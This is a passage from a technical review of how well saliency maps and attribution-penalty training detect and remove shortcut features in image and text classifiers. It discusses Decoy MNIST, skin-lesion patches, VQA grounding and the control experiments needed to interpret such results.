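Selection bias makes saliency maps look better in published cases than they are. Suppose 100 teams each use saliency maps to examine a model with a shortcut, ten of them find it, and only those ten write a paper. Readers will see ten successes and no failures, although the maps failed 90% of the time. False alarms are also likely to go unreported, since a team has little to publish if its map highlights a suspicious corner of an image but editing that corner doesn't change the prediction. Published discoveries may also favour tags and logos, because they make convincing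 pictures.

External tests have the same problem, though Zech and colleagues reported all five of their comparisons between internal and external performance, including the two without a significant drop. Lapuschkin and colleagues also reported that they had missed the aeroplane padding when they inspected the heatmaps. To estimate how often maps work, researchers would need to publish every search, including how many models and maps they examined, which cues they suspected, and how many of those cues they confirmed with edits. These records would still omit any shortcuts that everyone had missed.

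## Penalising attributions on decoy data

If the X-ray developers have confirmed that their network relies on the timestamp, they could retrain it with a loss that grows whenever the saliency map highlights the top-left corner. If the map shows what the network uses, this should stop the network from using the timestamp, and accuracy should recover on images where the timestamp no longer indicates cancer.

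Penalising attributions also offers a way to test attribution methods. An experimenter plants a cue, usually called a decoy, trains a model with the penalty, and measures accuracy on data where the decoy is uninformative. If accuracy recovers, the attribution may have been right, but a penalty can also work for other reasons.

### The right-for-the-right-reasons loss

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalise the gradient. For each training example $n$, a mask sets $A_{nd}=1$ if feature $d$ should be irrelevant and 0 otherwise. With $y_{nk}$ equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, $\hat y_{nk}$ the predicted probability of class $k$, and $\theta$ the network's weights, the loss is

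$$L=-\sum_{n,k}y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}+\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2+\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2.$$

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers. The second measures how sensitive the log probabilities are to each masked feature, and squares the result so that increases and decreases both count. The third keeps the weights small. Ross and colleagues shrink the gradient on irrelevant features instead of enlarging it on relevant ones because they don't know how large a relevant gradient should be.

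Choosing $\lambda_1$ is hard because the validation images usually contain the same decoy, so validation accuracy may be higher for a network that uses it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms of the loss are about the same size.

The main image test is Decoy MNIST, which adds a 4 × 4 grey patch to a random corner of each handwritten digit. In training, the patch's shade is $255-25y$ for digit $y$, so the patch is white for a 0 and dark grey for a 9. In the test set, the shade is random. A small network reached 96% test accuracy on ordinary digits. When trained on Decoy MNIST, it reached 99.6% accuracy in training but only 55% on the test set. Penalising attributions on the patches brought test accuracy back to the level for ordinary digits.

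### Penalising contextual decomposition

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, replaced the gradient with contextual decomposition. This method splits the network's raw scores into a part $\beta_S(x)$ that comes from a chosen group of features $S$ and a remainder, and carries both parts forward through every layer. The penalty is

$$\lambda\sum_i\sum_S\big\lVert\beta_S(x_i)-e_{i,S}\big\rVert_1,$$

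where $e_{i,S}$ is the contribution that the group should have, which is zero for a decoy. Training needs much less memory than with a gradient penalty, which requires differentiating a derivative.

On Decoy MNIST, accuracy averaged 60.1% without a penalty, 97.2% with the contextual decomposition penalty, 99.0% with the gradient penalty, and 97.8% with a penalty on expected gradients, a relative of integrated gradients. The dataset therefore barely separates the three attribution methods. A harder version gives each digit its own colour and inverts the colours at test time. Rieger and colleagues penalised the contributions of single pixels, since one pixel can reveal the colour but not the shape. Only the contextual decomposition penalty raised accuracy above chance (10%), and it reached only 31.0%. Accuracy was 10.0% with expected gradients and 0.2% with either the gradient penalty or no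 penalty.

They also used the skin-lesion images in which about half of the benign lesions, and none of the malignant ones, have a coloured patch nearby. These are the results on test images without patches:

| Training | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| No penalty, images with patches left out | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 0.89 | 0.61 |

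Leaving out every image with a patch improved the AUROC by only 0.01, so a penalty could have recovered little accuracy. The gradient penalty may have performed poorly more because of the training setup than because it used gradients, since memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to use small batches and a low learning rate.

### Diseased leaves on agar

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, studied a decoy that was in their data by accident. They trained networks to recognise a fungal disease in 2,410 images of sugar beet leaf discs on agar, a nutrient gel. A network using hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths, reached a balanced accuracy of 99%, but its Grad-CAM maps for diseased samples highlighted the agar instead of the leaf. Measurements confirmed that the agar under diseased leaves reflected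 light differently.

A plant physiologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason, so the researchers penalised gradients there. They applied the penalty at the last convolutional layer, where Grad-CAM works, and then replaced the background in the test images with a constant:

| Background in test images | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 95% |
| Average of background pixels | 81% | 87% |
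| Average of whole images | 50% | 82% |

The replacement test is good evidence that the penalty reduced reliance on the agar. The size of the reduction is less clear, because the unpenalised network's accuracy depended heavily on the replacement colour. The penalised network's accuracy also fell by 8 to 13 points, either because it still used the agar somewhat or because a flat background was unfamiliar.

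The cleaner Grad-CAM maps are much weaker evidence, because Schramowski and colleagues chose $\lambda_1$ by looking at the maps, and training directly penalised the gradients that Grad-CAM uses. With ordinary colour images, no setting between 0.1 and 1,000 produced acceptable maps in every run. In a similar experiment with the tagged horse photographs, the tag disappeared from the map and accuracy fell from 78% to 73%, but a clean map can't show whether the network had stopped using the tag.

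### Why a successful penalty is weak evidence for the attribution

The benefit of penalising attributions may come mostly from the mask that marks the decoy pixels. Schramowski and colleagues also planted shaded corner patches in pictures of clothing, which reduced test accuracy to 48%. A gradient penalty raised it to 85%, and so did adding three copies of each training image with the patch pixels randomised and the label unchanged. The second method uses the location of the patch but doesn't penalise any attribution.

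Another experiment by Ross and colleagues avoids this problem. They trained a network without a mask, marked the features where its gradient was largest, and trained a new network with a penalty on those features. On Decoy MNIST, one round restored the accuracy. Because the method relied on the gradient to locate the patch, this is better evidence for the gradient than any result with a mask supplied by the experimenter. A comparison network penalised on the same number of random pixels would make the evidence even stronger.

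General smoothing is another possible cause. If the mask covers every feature, the penalty makes the whole network less sensitive to its input, which can improve generalisation by itself. A penalty on a small region can have a similar effect, because shrinking all the gradients also shrinks those on the decoy. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) measured this on their own version of Decoy MNIST in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*. Training with the gradient penalty flattened the gradients on both the decoy and the digit, so the typical decoy gradient was small (0.0023) but still about 26% of the digit gradient.

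An attribution method can also miss a network's reliance on the decoy. In the original Decoy MNIST, the patch has only ten shades in training. A network's output could be flat around each of these shades and change sharply between them. Its gradient on the patch would then be zero for every training image, although the patch still determined the answer. Heo and colleagues produced a simple two-feature example in which the penalised network was insensitive to the decoy at the training points but not elsewhere. Much stronger weight regularisation fixed this. Testing with random shades would reveal such reliance, so it can't explain the recovery on Decoy MNIST. It could explain why an attribution map shows no reliance on the patch when nobody has run that test.

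Another limitation of the skin-lesion masks is that they mark only patches that are present, so training does not penalise the network for treating a missing patch as a sign of cancer. In the 2026 skin-lesion experiment, the network still relied on the absence of patches after training had moved much of the attribution off the patches.

A failed penalty doesn't prove that the attribution was wrong either. The penalty may have been too weak, or too hard to optimise.

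### Irrelevant regions that helped as much as relevant ones

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested whether the mask matters at all. In visual question answering, a network can often guess the answer from the question without using the image. The dataset VQA-CPv2 exposes this by changing how common each answer is between training and test. Two methods, HINT and SCR, try to help by training the network's gradients to favour image regions that people consider relevant. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with other regions:

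| Regions favoured in training | HINT, test accuracy | SCR, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changed every epoch | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The networks trained with relevant and irrelevant regions didn't differ significantly. Shrestha and colleagues think the extra loss interferes with training enough to make the network lose what it had learned about which answers are common. Training accuracy fell from 84.0% to between 70% and 76%, and on a dataset where the common answers stay the same, every version did worse than the original network. They also tried a loss that doesn't use regions and pushes the scores of all answers towards zero. Applied to a fixed 1% of the training data, this loss gave 48.9% accuracy.

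The relevant regions did have some effect on the gradients. The region with the highest sensitivity was among the three most relevant for about 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's. These shares were higher than with the other regions, but accuracy was no different.

*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) defends the general approach, arguing that the usual training and test data lack much of the visual information that questions require, which hides the benefit of using the right image regions. In one dataset, matching objects by location marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, while matching by meaning marked 2.6.

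Visual question answering also differs from Decoy MNIST in that its shortcut is in the question, so no mask over the image can cover it, whereas a mask over a grey patch covers the decoy exactly. The random-region result shows that higher accuracy on shifted data isn't enough to credit the mask or the attribution with the improvement. Because of this difference, though, it doesn't show that the masks in Decoy MNIST were useless. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, reached a similar conclusion for tasks that include medical images. Training with expert masks improved generalisation, but the improvement wasn't closely related to how far the maps had moved towards the marked regions.

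### Changing the decoy instead of penalising its attribution

Heo and colleagues dispense with attribution and train the network to give the right answer however the masked features change. For an input $x$ with mask $m$, they minimise

$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\alpha\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty\le\kappa}\ell\big(f(x+\epsilon\odot m),y\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss for a wrong answer, $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term, and $\kappa$ limits the change to each masked feature. One version searches for the worst change by taking several gradient steps. A simpler version adds random noise to the masked features.

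Their Decoy MNIST is harder than the original. The decoy fills half of the image, and the decoy and digit swap places at random. The table gives the accuracy on the worst group, which is a digit for Decoy MNIST, a class for leaves, and a combination of diagnosis and patch for skin lesions:

| Training | Decoy MNIST | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
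| Contextual decomposition penalty | 10.0% | 54.2% | 60.9% |
| Random noise | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Worst-case changes | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Worst-case changes and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

Contextual decomposition did well on the original Decoy MNIST but failed completely on this version, so success with one decoy does not reliably predict success with another. Heo and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the different set-up.

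Adding random noise to each pixel is a poor way to weaken a decoy that covers many pixels, because a network can average the noise away. Suppose each of $D$ decoy pixels equals the label plus independent noise of variance 1, and one genuine feature equals the label plus independent noise of variance $1/K$. The best linear model gives the decoy pixels a combined weight of $D/(D+K)$. With $K=10$, this is 50% for ten pixels and more than 97% for 392, which is half of a 28 × 28 image. Changing the whole decoy's shade by a single random amount would avoid this, because all its pixels would share the same noise.

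The skin-lesion result is less impressive than it looks in the table. With the gradient penalty, accuracy on benign lesions without a patch rose from 55.9% to 67.1%, but accuracy on malignant lesions fell from 79.6% to 63.2%. The average of the two fell from 67.8% to 65.2% with the penalty and rose only to 70.0% with the combined method. A network that stopped treating a missing patch as a sign of malignancy would call fewer patch-free lesions malignant, but so would any network with a general bias towards "benign".

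A test on ImageNet photographs is clearer because it changes the irrelevant regions directly. Adding noise to those regions reduced accuracy by 8.9 points after ordinary training, 6.1 after training with the gradient penalty, 3.6 after training with worst-case changes, and 0.8 after training with both. The gradient penalty also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 96.4% to 88.3%, which fits the concern about smoothing.

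### Results from 2025

More recent work studies shortcuts that are harder to isolate. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) finds that regularisation works when the shortcut correlates only with known concepts, but quickly becomes less effective as its correlation with unknown concepts rises. Even in the first case, methods that worked in linear models failed in neural networks. *MiMu* (2025) cites evidence that suppressing one shortcut can strengthen others, so a model that no longer relies on the planted decoy may have come to rely on another shortcut.

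For text, *DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) applies integrated gradients to BERT to score the words in a training example, masks the highest-scoring ones, and penalises differences between the model's outputs for the original and masked versions. Some high-scoring words carry real meaning, such as "excellent" in a film review, so *DBR* masks words more often in examples whose label a second model can predict confidently from those words alone.

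| Task | Ordinary test data, before and after | Challenge data, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 84.5%, 84.5% | 62.4%, 68.6% |
| Whether evidence supports a claim | 85.6%, 86.4% | 55.1%, 59.2% |
| Whether two questions mean the same | 91.0%, 90.7% | 33.5%, 41.8% |

These gains come with almost no loss of performance on ordinary data, but they are weak evidence that integrated gradients found the shortcuts. The challenge data for the first and third tasks target models that rely on word overlap between two sentences. Masking almost any shared word reduces that overlap, so random masking might help as well.

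### Controls that make the evidence informative

The first control is to repeat the training with random masks of the same size, tuning the penalty's strength just as carefully. If accuracy recovers equally well, the cause is smoothing or some other side effect. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) shows how to build such masks for Decoy MNIST. Its arbitrary masks cover neither the digit nor the patch, and its incomplete masks cover half of the patch. A second control is to use the correct mask without attribution, by randomising the patch's shade during training. This separates the attribution's contribution from the mask's.

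The second control is to change the decoy after training. On Decoy MNIST, this means keeping the digit fixed, giving the patch each of the ten shades in turn, and recording the network's raw scores as well as its answers. The earlier advice about testing for reliance on absence and repeating the edits with a control network also applies.

The third is to compute maps with an attribution method that played no part in the penalty. Integrated gradients, for example, could reveal a network whose output is flat at the ten training shades but changes between them, because the path from a black baseline passes through the shades in between. Rieger and colleagues similarly checked their skin-lesion network with Grad-CAM, which gave the patches less attribution after training. But both methods can miss a network's reliance on the patch. If changing the patch still changes the output, the penalty has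 failed, even if neither map highlights the patch.
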